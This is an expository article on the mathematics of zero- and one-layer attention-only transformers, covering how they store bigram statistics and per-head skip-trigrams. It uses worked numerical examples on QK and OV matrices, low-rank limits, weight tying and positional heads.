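# Bigram and Skip-Trigram Statistics in Zero- and One-Layer Attention-Only Transformers

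## The two smallest transformers and the statistics they can hold

The transformer is the standard neural network design for large language models. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, passes the text through 96 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier places in the text to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each place separately. GPT-3 is far too large to write out by hand, but a one-layer transformer without MLPs is small enough to write out as tables of statistics about pieces of text, and a transformer with no layers is just one such table.

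Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic worked out these tables in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, published on 22 December 2021. Researchers in their field, mechanistic interpretability, try to recover a network's computation from its weights, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into source code. An earlier project had applied this approach to vision models, but nothing comparable existed for language models. Because modern language models are so large and complex, the team found it most fruitful to start with the simplest possible transformers and work upwards, hoping to find the same patterns in larger models. They left out the MLPs partly because they had made much less progress in understanding them. They claim little novelty for the algebra and credit earlier work with the same decomposition, but they added its use for interpreting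 a trained model.

### From text to a probability

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are often words or pieces of words. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. For example, "thanks for all the" might become 5, 4000, 10532, 2224 (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). Elhage and colleagues' models have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

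These numbers are only labels, so tokens 5 and 6 are not necessarily related. The model therefore represents a token as a one-hot vector $t$, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else. The embedding matrix $W_E$ has one column per token, so the product $W_E t$ is the column for that token. This column is the token's embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. It is 768 numbers long in most of the models that Elhage and colleagues studied.

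The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one row per token in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by the model's final vector gives each token a score, called its logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. Adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to one logit doubles that token's odds against each of the others.

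During training, the correct next token is already in the text. The surprisal of that token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. In the three-token example, it is 0.41 if the first token comes next and 2.41 if the third does. The cross-entropy loss is the average surprisal over a large amount of text, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies of next tokens, given the part of the context the model can use. For very small models, that part of the context largely determines which statistics they can learn.

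### Bigrams and skip-trigrams

A bigram is a pair of adjacent tokens. *Corpora and Smoothing* (University of Toronto, 2026), a set of lecture slides, gives bigram counts from a collection of spoken questions about restaurants in Berkeley, California. "To" follows "want" 608 times, "Chinese" follows it 6 times, "lunch" 5 times and "eat" once. Dividing each count by the number of times "want" occurs gives the bigram statistics for "want", which are the probabilities of each next word given only the current one. Words before "want" don't affect these probabilities, so "I want" and "do they want" lead to the same prediction.

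A skip-trigram has three tokens with a gap after the first, written "A … B C". In "whisper … , “", an earlier "whisper" and a current comma make an opening quotation mark more likely. A comma alone is weak evidence of what comes next, but if a verb of speaking appears earlier, direct speech is a good guess. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) examined this pattern in a trained one-layer model and reports that, of the 100 largest weights linking one part of the attention layer to a quotation mark, 99 belonged to a verb such as "say", "shout" or "whisper" followed by a comma or colon.

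The three tokens in a skip-trigram are named for their roles in attention. "Whisper" is the source token, the comma is the destination token (always the current token), and the quotation mark is the output token, whose logit changes. The gap between source and destination can be any length.

### One attention head

A transformer keeps a running vector for every position in the text, called the residual stream. The vector $x_i$ at position $i$ starts as the embedding of the token there. An attention layer contains several heads, and each head updates the vector at position $i$ in four steps.

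1. It scores the tokens so far. The head multiplies $x_i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and multiplies the vector at each position $j$, up to and including $i$ itself, by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The score for position $j$ is the dot product of the query and that key: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results.
2. It applies the softmax to the scores. This gives attention weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive and add up to 1. Positions after $i$ get a weight of zero, since otherwise the model could read off the answer it has to predict.
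3. It takes a weighted sum of values. A third matrix, $W_V$, turns the vector at each position into a value, and the head adds up these values in proportion to the attention weights.
4. It adds the result to the running vector. A fourth matrix, $W_O$, first brings the sum back to the length of the running vector.

If three positions score 2, 1 and 0, the same arithmetic gives them 67%, 24% and 9% of the head's sum. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large share.

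The four matrices only ever occur in pairs. The score is $x_i^T W_Q^T W_K\, x_j$, so a single matrix $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$ can replace the first two. The head takes $A_{ij} W_O W_V\, x_j$ from position $j$, so $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ can replace the other two. $W_{QK}$ governs where the head takes information from, and $W_{OV}$ governs how that information affects the destination. This form is useful for reading the weights, but running a model in it would be very inefficient, as Elhage and colleagues point out.

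*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) divides each attention score by the square root of the query vector's dimension, which keeps the scores from growing too large in training. Elhage and colleagues omit the division, but because the divisor is constant, $W_{QK}$ can absorb it.

### The two models in full

With no layers, nothing happens between embedding and unembedding. The logits at position $i$ are

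$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i .$$

The product $W_U W_E$ is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The column for "want" holds the logits of every possible next token when the current token is "want". No information from earlier positions can reach the prediction, so the zero-layer transformer can at best reproduce bigram statistics. The route straight from embedding to unembedding is called the direct path, and every larger transformer has it too.

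In the one-layer model, each head $h$ adds its output to the running vector before the unembedding:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U \Big( W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j \Big).$$

Multiplying out the bracket gives

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, \big( W_U W^h_{OV} W_E \big)\, t_j .$$

Elhage and colleagues write the same thing for all positions at once as

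$$T = \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes \big( W_U W^h_{OV} W_E \big).$$

The matrix to the left of $\otimes$ mixes information across positions, and the matrix to the right acts on the vector at each position. In the direct path, the left matrix is the identity, $\mathrm{Id}$, so no information moves between positions.

The formula is a sum because heads add their output to the running vector without overwriting it, and because the unembedding is a matrix multiplication, which acts on each part of a sum separately. Textbooks usually describe a layer that concatenates the outputs of its heads and multiplies the result by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head, so the product becomes a sum with one term for each head. Every head in a one-layer model therefore works from the bare embeddings and receives nothing from the other heads.

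The softmax inside each head is the one nonlinear step. To deal with it, Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model once on a text, recording all the attention weights, and then running it again with those weights held fixed. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, so each term can be studied separately.

Each head now has two tables of its own, both with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

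- The QK matrix, $W_E^T W^h_{QK} W_E$, gives the score of every source token for every destination token, before the softmax.
- The OV matrix, $W_U W^h_{OV} W_E$, gives the amount by which every source token, at full attention, changes the logit of every output token.

A skip-trigram combines one QK entry with one OV entry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the QK entry for a comma and "whisper" is high enough for the head to put half its attention on "whisper", and that the OV entry for "whisper" and the quotation mark is 4. The head then adds 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the logit of the quotation mark, which multiplies its odds by about 7.4. The direct path adds the comma's own contribution. Elhage and colleagues therefore describe the one-layer model as a bigram model together with several skip-trigram models, one for each head. The attention on "whisper" depends on the other tokens' scores as well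 as the QK entry, since the weights have to add up to 1.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each of these tables has 2.5 billion entries. The model stores far fewer numbers because each table is a product of much thinner matrices, and so has low rank.

### What the equations leave out

Leaving out the MLPs is the most serious omission. Elhage and colleagues say MLPs make up two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and they expect attention alone to explain less than the remaining third, since many heads interact with MLPs. The algebra above also can't be carried through an MLP, because its nonlinear function doesn't turn a sum of inputs into a sum of separate outputs. MLPs can also take part in skip-trigrams. The quotation-mark weights in *Weight-based Decomposition* come from a model with an MLP, and they measure how that MLP combines the verb, brought in by a head, with the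 comma already in place.

Ignoring biases, the constants that many networks add after a matrix multiplication, changes almost nothing. A model can reproduce them with an extra dimension that always equals 1, and in an attention-only transformer they mostly add a fixed amount to each token's logit.

A typical transformer applies layer normalization before each layer and again before the unembedding. It subtracts the mean from the running vector, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. Everything except the division can be merged into the neighbouring weights. The division before the first attention layer can be applied to all the embeddings in advance, because the vector there depends only on the token. The division before the unembedding depends on everything the heads have added, so it can't be done in advance. It multiplies all the terms at a given position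 by the same factor, so the tables still show correctly which tokens each term favours, but they don't record how the size of the logits, and with it the confidence of the prediction, varies from one text to another.

Finally, the equations omit position, because there are several ways to encode word order and including one would have complicated every equation. The models of Elhage and colleagues add position information just before computing queries and keys, so it affects where a head attends but never enters the OV matrix or the direct path. The token tables are therefore still a fair guide to most heads. But the one-layer models tend to have a few heads that attend mainly by position, such as one that always favours the current or previous token, and a QK matrix built from tokens alone is little help in predicting where those heads attend.

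## The zero-layer transformer as a compressed bigram table

Training would push the zero-layer transformer's table, $W_U W_E$, towards the logarithms of the bigram probabilities if its entries were unrestricted. The table's low rank limits how closely it can match them.

### The best possible table

Let $\pi_a$ be the share of positions in the training text where the current token is $a$, and let $p(b|a)$ be the fraction of those positions where $b$ comes next. If the model gives $b$ the probability $q(b|a)$, the cross-entropy loss is

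$$L = -\sum_a \pi_a \sum_b p(b|a) \log q(b|a).$$

Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, write the loss of any next-token model this way, with a whole context in place of the single token $a$. For each $a$, the inner sum splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_b p(b|a) \log q(b|a) = -\sum_b p(b|a) \log p(b|a) + \sum_b p(b|a) \log \frac{p(b|a)}{q(b|a)}.$$

The first part is the entropy of the next token, which depends only on the text. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when $q(b|a) = p(b|a)$ for every $b$. So the loss can't fall below the average entropy, and it equals it only if the model reproduces the bigram probabilities.

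Now let $\ell_{ba}$ be the logit in row $b$ and column $a$. The softmax turns column $a$ into the right probabilities if and only if

$$\ell_{ba} = \log p(b|a) + c_a,$$

where $c_a$ can be any number, as long as it is the same for the whole column. This is the sense in which, as Elhage and colleagues put it, the optimal table approximates the bigram log-likelihood. The free constants matter when reading a trained table. A logit of 6 in one column and 2 in another doesn't mean that the first bigram is likelier, because the columns may have different constants. Only differences within a column have a meaning.

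### A corpus of four tokens

Suppose the training text repeats these four sentences over and over: "dogs chase cats . dogs chase cats . dogs chase dogs . cats chase cats ." Each word is a token, and so is the full stop. One repetition gives these bigram counts:

| Next token | after "dogs" | after "cats" | after "chase" | after "." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| cats | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
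| chase | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| . | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Every token occurs four times, so each count of 3 becomes a probability of 0.75 and each count of 1 becomes 0.25. Their logarithms are −0.29 and −1.39, which differ by 1.10, the logarithm of 3. The entropy is 0.56 in every column, so no model that sees only the current token can have a loss below 0.56.

A model of width 2 can come very close to that. One set of weights that works is:

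| Token | Embedding | Unembedding |
|---|---|---|
| dogs | (−5, 0.55) | (1, 1) |
| cats | (−5, −0.55) | (1, −1) |
| chase | (5, −0.55) | (−1, 1) |
| . | (5, 0.55) | (−1, −1) |

After "chase", the logit of "cats" is 5 × 1 + (−0.55) × (−1) = 5.55. The logits of "dogs", the full stop and "chase" are 4.45, −4.45 and −5.55. The softmax gives "cats" about 75%, "dogs" about 25%, and the other two tokens about 0.005% combined. The first coordinate determines whether an animal is likely to come next, and the second sets the three-to-one ratio of "cats" to "dogs".

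"Chase chase" never occurs, so its probability is 0 and the ideal logit is minus infinity, which no finite weights can produce. If $M$ replaces the 5 in the embeddings, the unseen tokens in each column together get a probability of about $e^{-2M}$, and the loss exceeds its floor by about the same amount. At $M = 5$ the excess is 0.000045, and at $M = 10$ it is 0.000000002. Increasing $M$ always lowers the loss slightly, so the loss approaches its floor but never reaches it.

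Zhao and colleagues prove a general version for models at least as wide as their vocabulary. As a penalty on large weights shrinks towards zero, the gaps between next tokens that do occur settle at the logarithms of their probability ratios, like the 1.10 above, while the gap between those tokens and the ones that never occur grows without limit. The growing part depends only on which pairs occur, not how often. Two contexts with the same set of possible next tokens therefore end up with vectors pointing in the same direction, even if the probabilities differ. For example, "dogs" and "cats" are only ever followed by "chase" and the full stop, so their embeddings become more nearly parallel as $M$ grows.

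The shrinking penalty stands in for very long training. Zhao and colleagues call this equivalence heuristic, but they saw the predicted pattern in a four-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 104 and a width of 128, trained to within about 0.0001 of its lowest possible loss. Training on a large corpus normally stops much earlier, so unseen pairs keep a small positive probability. This is usually helpful, because many unseen bigrams are good English. A vocabulary of 50,000 allows 2.5 billion bigrams, and a text of a billion tokens can contain at most a billion of them.

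### What 768 dimensions can hold

With 50,000 tokens and a width of 768, $W_U$ and $W_E$ contain 2 × 50,000 × 768 = 76.8 million numbers. They stand in for a table of 2.5 billion entries, about 33 times as many. (The four-token model saves nothing, since its two matrices and its table both have 16 entries.)

This compression restricts which bigram tables the model can represent. Each column of $W_U W_E$ is a weighted sum of the same 768 columns of $W_U$, and the current token's embedding supplies the weights. A table's rank is the smallest number of columns from which all the others can be built this way, so the rank of $W_U W_E$ can't exceed 768.

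Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, worked out when such a product can match a set of probabilities exactly. Let $A$ be the table of true log-probabilities. As shown above, the tables that give the right predictions are $A$ and those obtained by adding a constant to each of its columns. An exact match requires a width at least equal to the smallest rank among these tables. Adding the constants changes the rank by at most 1, so a match is impossible if the width is less than the rank of $A$ minus 1. At width 768, a rank of 770 or more rules it out. In a zero-layer model, a width at least equal to the smallest rank also guarantees that matching weights exist, because every token has its own freely adjustable embedding.

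The argument assumes that no probability is zero, so it applies to a bigram table only after smoothing, such as adding a small count to every pair. A smoothed table from real text almost certainly has rank far above 770, because random variation in the counts is enough to make most columns linearly independent. Yang and colleagues argue that natural language itself has high rank because it depends strongly on context, but they present this as a hypothesis that would be hard to prove.

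A high rank doesn't mean that the approximation is bad, however. Yang and colleagues tested recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time, on news text with a vocabulary of 10,000. The log-probabilities from an ordinary softmax model of width 400 had rank 400. Averaging the outputs of 15 softmaxes, which removes the limit, raised the rank to 9,981 at a width of only 280. The best perplexity ($e$ raised to the power of the average surprisal) improved from 57.3 to 54.4 among models that don't adapt to the test text as they read it, and from 51.1 to 47.7 among models that do. These changes lower the loss by only 0.05 and 0.07. With 3 softmaxes the rank was already 6,467, but the perplexity was 58.6, against 58.8 for an earlier ordinary model at the same stage of training. So most of the extra rank came before most of the improvement. These networks used long contexts,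 so the numbers don't carry over directly to a bigram table, but they suggest that rank alone is a poor measure of how much a narrow model loses.

The rank limit also restricts how a model can order its predictions. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, show that with four tokens and two dimensions, only 12 of the 24 possible orders can occur. A token can never come first if its unembedding vector lies inside the convex hull of the other tokens' vectors. The four unembeddings in the example above are the corners of a square, so each of them can come first. Of the 150 language and translation models they tested, only 13, all translation models, had tokens that could never come first, and those tokens were mostly rare and noisy. Putting the right token first is evidently not a problem for real models, though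 matching the full set of probabilities is harder.

### Tokens on a circle

An extreme case shows this difference. Suppose each token has only one possible successor, so the ideal model predicts it with certainty. Let the unembedding vectors of the $N$ tokens be equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1, and let each token's embedding be its successor's unembedding vector multiplied by a scale $s$. These vectors need only two dimensions.

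The logit of each next token is then $s$ times the cosine of the angle between that token and the correct successor. This angle is zero for the successor itself, so the successor has the highest logit, $s$. The most likely prediction is therefore correct for every token, for any choice of successors and any vocabulary size.

But the successor's neighbours on the circle are only an angle of $2\pi/N$ away. Their logits fall short by

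$$s\left(1 - \cos\frac{2\pi}{N}\right) \approx \frac{2\pi^2}{N^2}\, s.$$

With $N = 50{,}000$, the gap is about 0.000000008 of the scale. A gap of 10, which would give the successor a probability of 99.99%, requires a scale of about 1.27 billion. 32-bit arithmetic can't represent that gap, because numbers of this size are 128 apart. At a scale of 1,000, the model still always ranks the successor first, but gives it a probability of only about 0.16%, because hundreds of neighbours have almost the same logit. The resulting loss of 6.4 is very poor, though spreading the probability evenly over all 50,000 tokens would give 10.8.

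Going from 2 dimensions to 768 removes this problem. Among 50,000 random vectors of length 1 in 768 dimensions, even the closest pair typically has a dot product of only about 0.22. If these vectors replace the points on the circle, a scale of about 13 is enough for a gap of 10 at every token. A model of realistic width can therefore easily represent tokens that have a single successor. A token like "the" is much harder to represent because thousands of words can follow it, each with its own probability, and the model has to fit all of them with the 768 numbers in one embedding.

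### Which errors training leaves behind

The standard way to compress a table that doesn't fit into 768 dimensions is a truncated singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the table of a given rank with the smallest total squared error, counting every cell equally. A zero-layer transformer has the same rank limit, but training produces a different table.

The difference comes from the loss. Suppose each logit is off by a small amount $\delta_{ba}$ from its ideal value. The increase in the loss is then approximately

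$$\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a \pi_a \sum_b p(b|a)\,\big(\delta_{ba} - \bar\delta_a\big)^2,$$

where $\bar\delta_a$ is the average error in column $a$, weighted by $p(b|a)$. Subtracting this average removes the constant that the softmax ignores. Each remaining error has the weight $\pi_a\, p(b|a)$, which is simply the pair's share of all the bigrams in the text. In the restaurant questions, "want to" occurs 608 times and "want eat" once, so a squared error on "want to" weighs 608 times as much. An SVD would treat the two alike. It would also try to reproduce the constant in each column, and it can't handle the infinite entries for unseen pairs at all.

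The approximation only holds for small errors. The effect of a large error depends heavily on whether the logit is too high or too low. If a next token has a probability of 0.001 and its logit is 10 too low, the average surprisal after that current token rises by 0.009. If the logit is 10 too high, the average surprisal rises by 3.1, because most of the probability moves from the other tokens to this one. The training loss therefore penalizes a model much less for making rare continuations far too unlikely than for making them far too likely.

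Frequency also affects the speed of learning. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) analyses a bigram model with a full table and a squared-error loss. Under plain gradient descent, the model learns the predictions for each current token at a rate proportional to that token's frequency. Because the table has no rank limit, frequency affects only how soon each part becomes accurate, whereas in a compressed table it also affects where errors remain after training.

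### Word embeddings as matrix factorization

Researchers had already found a factorized table of this kind in word embeddings, the vectors that language software used to represent words before transformers. The popular program word2vec learned two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for the word as a neighbour of others. Its method, skip-gram with negative sampling, took pairs of nearby words from a text, added $k$ random pairs for each real one, and adjusted the vectors so that their dot products distinguished real pairs from random ones.

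Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, asked what table these dot products form. If the vectors have enough dimensions, each dot product can vary independently, so one can find its best value by setting the derivative of the training objective to zero. For a word $a$ and a neighbour $b$, the result is

$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} - \log k.$$

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the pair, which measures how much more often the two words occur together than they would by chance. For bigrams, it equals $\log p(b|a) - \log P(b)$, so it leaves out how common $b$ is overall. A zero-layer transformer's logits have to include this, because common tokens need higher logits after almost every current token. Levy and Goldberg found a closer match in noise-contrastive estimation, a related training method whose optimum is the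 log conditional probability minus $\log k$. The $\log k$ would cancel in a softmax. However, their pairs came from a window of two words on either side, so the pairs don't show which word came first.

In the same work, Levy and Goldberg compared training with SVD on 1.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia. With $k = 1$ and 1,000 dimensions, the trained vectors were 7.4% away from the best possible value of the objective, and the SVD was 24.2% away. Before the SVD, they set all negative and unseen cells to zero to avoid infinite entries. The full altered table was within 0.0001% of the optimum, so nearly all of the SVD's error came from the compression. But at 100 and 500 dimensions, the SVD was slightly closer to the optimum than the trained vectors (26.1% against 31.4%, and 25.2% against 29.4%). Training weights errors by frequency, as this objective requires, but it doesn't always find the best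 solution.

### Why the unembedding doesn't undo the embedding

Elhage and colleagues note that, despite its name, the unembedding $W_U$ should not be expected to invert the embedding $W_E$. If it did, the table would have high logits on the diagonal and low ones everywhere else, and the model would predict that every token repeats itself, as in "want want want". A token's embedding has to encode which tokens follow it, while its unembedding has to encode which tokens precede it. For example, "Obama" often follows "Barack", so the embedding of "Barack" and the unembedding of "Obama" should have a large dot product. This places no requirement on the embedding of "Obama" or the unembedding of "Barack".

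In large models with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, the two can be very different. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared them in a version of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The average cosine similarity between a token's embedding and its own unembedding was 0.012, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. Applying the best-fitting linear map from one set of vectors to the other raised the average to 0.574, so the two matrices contain related information in a different arrangement. OLMo-1B has many layers between its embedding and unembedding, so this is only indirect evidence about a zero-layer model.

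Many models nevertheless use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, with $W_U = W_E^T$. This weight tying saves a lot of memory in small models. In Pythia 70M, which is untied, the embedding matrices make up over 73% of the parameters. Tying has a serious drawback in a zero-layer transformer because it makes the bigram table symmetric. The table becomes $W_E^T W_E$, whose entries for $b$ after $a$ and for $a$ after $b$ are both the dot product of the two tokens' embeddings.

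The softmax divides each column by its own total, $Z_a = \sum_b e^{\ell_{ba}}$, so the probabilities don't have to be symmetric. A tied zero-layer model still produces each pair of tokens equally often in either order. In a long generated text, token $a$ appears in proportion to $Z_a$, and $b$ follows it with probability $e^{\ell_{ba}}/Z_a$. The pair "$a\,b$" therefore appears in proportion to $e^{\ell_{ba}}$, as does "$b\,a$", so the model would write "Obama Barack" as often as "Barack Obama".

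Tying also makes repetition hard to avoid. A token's logit for following itself is the squared length of its vector, which can't be negative. Goldberg and Levy (2014), in *word2vec Explained*, give this as a reason to use separate vectors for words and their neighbours, since "dog" rarely appears next to "dog". The longest vector's dot product with itself is at least as large as its dot product with any other vector, so the model can't make any other token a likelier successor to that token than the token itself.

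Under these constraints, the best a tied model can do on the four-token corpus, at any width, is to give all four tokens the same probability, for a loss of 1.39. Symmetry gives "chase cats" and "cats chase" the same logit, so the three-to-one preferences cancel out. That alone would raise the lowest possible loss from 0.56 to 0.69. The squared length of the vector "dogs + cats − chase − ." also can't be negative, so the logits for pairs within the two groups (animals, and "chase" with the full stop) must on average be at least as high as the logits for pairs across them. But every bigram in the corpus goes from one group to the other, so the model can't give the pairs that occur a higher average logit than the pairs that don't.

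In deeper models, the layers in between can change the vector before it reaches the unembedding, so tying doesn't force the final predictions to be symmetric. GPT-2 used tied weights, and so do many smaller recent models, including Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2, according to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026). Larger models tend to keep the matrices separate. The Qwen3 family ties them in models with up to 4 billion parameters and separates them from 8 billion up. Lopardo and colleagues compared the tied matrix of one OLMo-1B model with the separate matrices of another and found it closer to the unembedding (0.719 after a linear map) than to the embedding (0.525). They attribute this to early training, when the signal from the output side is much stronger. The two models were trained on different versions of the data, but the same pattern appeared in GPT-Neo (tied) and Pythia (untied), which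 had the same training data.

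## Reading skip-trigram tables from the heads of a one-layer transformer

The one-layer models of Elhage and colleagues typically have 12 heads, and therefore 24 QK and OV matrices in total. The team looked for skip-trigrams by searching these matrices for their largest entries.

### The procedure

For a single head, the procedure has five steps:

1. Multiply out the QK matrix, $W_E^T W_{QK} W_E$, and the OV matrix, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$.
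2. Choose a source token. It has one column in each matrix.
3. Find the largest entries in its QK column. Their rows give the destination tokens.
4. Find the largest entries in its OV column. Their rows give the output tokens.
5. Join the results as "source … destination output".

For example, *Differences in Copying Patterns as Depth Varies*, a reader's summary, goes through one of the published lists, for the source token "perfect". The top destinations are "are", "looks", "is" and "provides", and the top outputs are "perfect", "super", "absolute" and "pure". Joining every destination to every output gives 16 skip-trigrams, including "perfect … looks super" and "perfect … provides absolute". The head promotes all 16 because it stores destinations and outputs in separate tables.

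Elhage and colleagues picked source tokens that showed interesting behaviour. For each one, they listed the top destinations and outputs in order and marked any they skipped. They also published the largest entries of several models without selection.

The OV matrix needs the unembedding on its output side. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) describes a variant that uses the embedding matrix on both sides. This makes no difference in a model with tied weights. In an untied model, a token's embedding and unembedding can be nearly orthogonal, so the variant could list the wrong output tokens.

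### A head with one dimension

A head's dimension is the length of its queries, keys and values, usually 64 in these models. If it is 1, each of these is a single number, so four numbers per token describe the head: a query $q$, a key $k$, a value $v$, and an output weight $u$, which determines how the head's output changes that token's logit. The QK entry for destination $d$ and source $s$ is $q_d k_s$, and the OV entry for output $o$ and source $s$ is $u_o v_s$, so each matrix is the outer product of two vectors.

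Take a vocabulary of four tokens, with these invented numbers:

| Token | $q$ | $k$ | $v$ | $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whisper | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| road | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| comma | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| quotation mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The QK matrix is:

| Destination | source "whisper" | source "road" | source comma | source quotation mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whisper | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| road | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
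| comma | 4 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| quotation mark | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The OV matrix is:

| Output | source "whisper" | source "road" | source comma | source quotation mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whisper | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| road | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| comma | −4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| quotation mark | 4 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

In the "whisper" columns, the largest QK entry belongs to the comma and the largest OV entry to the quotation mark, so the skip-trigram is "whisper … , “". For "road", the same steps give "road … road ,". The columns for the comma and the quotation mark contain only zeros, so the head adds nothing when it attends to either.

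The "road" skip-trigram is a side effect of the head being one-dimensional. Every column of the OV matrix is a multiple of $u$, so a source with a positive value promotes the outputs in one order and a source with a negative value promotes them in the reverse order. "Whisper" makes a comma less likely, so "road", whose value has the opposite sign, must make it more likely. In a head of dimension 64, each column is a combination of 64 vectors like $u$, which allows far more variety, but the columns still can't all vary independently.

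### Freezing the attention pattern

An OV entry gives a source token's effect on an output logit when the head attends fully to that token, which doesn't always happen in real text. The two runs with frozen attention weights, described earlier, show how much the source token contributes in a particular text.

Suppose the text is "whisper road ,". At the comma, the scores are 4, −2 and 0, so the first run records weights of 0.980 for "whisper", 0.002 for "road" and 0.018 for the comma itself. In the second run, "whisper" adds 0.980 × 4 = 3.92 to the logit of the quotation mark, "road" subtracts 0.005, and the comma adds nothing, for a total of 3.91. The logits are linear in the tokens because they are a sum of separate contributions from each token. The destination token affects these contributions only through the attention weights. If a comma and a full stop give "whisper" the same attention,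 "whisper" changes the logits by the same amount at both.

The method is limited because it keeps the attention weights fixed when the text changes. Replacing "whisper" with a second "road" while keeping the recorded weights makes the head lower the logit of the quotation mark by 1.96. If the model runs normally on "road road ,", the scores are −2, −2 and 0, the comma takes 79% of the attention, and the logit falls by only 0.43. The frozen run correctly gives the effect of a token the head already attends to, but attention depends on the rest of the text. The main objection to describing one-layer models as sets of skip-trigrams is based on this dependence.

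### Skip-trigrams beyond copying

Most of the heads that Elhage and colleagues examined mainly copy, raising the logit of the token they attend to. The largest entries in the heads' skip-trigram tables also include other patterns, many of which depend on how the tokenizer splits the text.

One example is "Israel … K nes", which is hard to make sense of without knowing that Israel's parliament is the Knesset, whose first two tokens are "K" and "nes". Thousands of words and names start with "K", so a bigram model must spread its prediction over many continuations. An earlier "Israel" makes "nes" much more plausible. For obscure skip-trigrams like this one, Elhage and colleagues suggest typing the pieces into a search engine and looking at the autocompletions.

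Other entries reflect the conventions of markup languages. LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics, writes the Greek letter λ as a backslash followed by "lambda". The tokenizer doesn't merge the backslash with the word after it, so the model must predict a command from the backslash. One head uses an earlier "lambda" to predict "lambda" after a dollar sign and backslash, which open a formula. HTML, the language of web pages, writes a non-breaking space as an ampersand followed by "nbsp". Another entry uses an earlier "nbsp" to raise the probability of "nbsp" after an ampersand. In both entries, the head copies the source token after a destination where the syntax calls for such a token.

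A head can use indentation because the tokenizer merges runs of whitespace. A line of code that begins with eight spaces can start with a single token for all eight, and this token records how deeply the line is nested. A head that attends to it has information about the structure of the program, even though the head can't count spaces or match brackets. If the tokenizer kept every space separate, no single source token would carry this information.

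These examples show that one pair of tokens can capture a fact about politics or programming. But Elhage and colleagues chose them for being striking, so we can't tell from them how common such patterns are or how much they reduce the loss.

### Heads that attend by position

The QK matrix can't reveal the few heads that attend mainly by position, but the full attention score can.

Let $p_i$ be the vector that the models of Elhage and colleagues add for position $i$. If $e_d$ and $e_s$ are the embeddings of the destination token at position $i$ and the source token at position $j$, the score has four parts:

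$$(e_d + p_i)^T W_{QK} (e_s + p_j) = e_d^T W_{QK} e_s + e_d^T W_{QK} p_j + p_i^T W_{QK} e_s + p_i^T W_{QK} p_j .$$

The first part is the QK entry. The last part depends only on the two positions, and in a mainly positional head it varies much more than the other parts.

The position vectors in these models are sinusoidal, meaning that they consist of sine and cosine waves of different lengths. A head can use them to find the previous token by means of a rotation. Take a single wave, with $p_i = (\cos \omega i, \sin \omega i)$. Moving back one position rotates this vector by the angle $\omega$, whatever the value of $i$. If $W_{QK}$ contains that rotation, the last part of the score becomes

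$$\cos\big(\omega (i - 1 - j)\big),$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 at $j = i - 1$, the previous token. One wave isn't enough, however. With $\omega = 1$, the token six places further back scores 0.96, because the wave has almost completed a full turn. Longer waves separate the two.

The OV matrix of a positional head is still useful. If a head always attends to the previous token, its OV matrix gives the effect of that token on the prediction for the next token, and the three tokens of the skip-trigram are adjacent. If a head attends to the current token, its OV matrix adds to the bigram statistics in the direct path.

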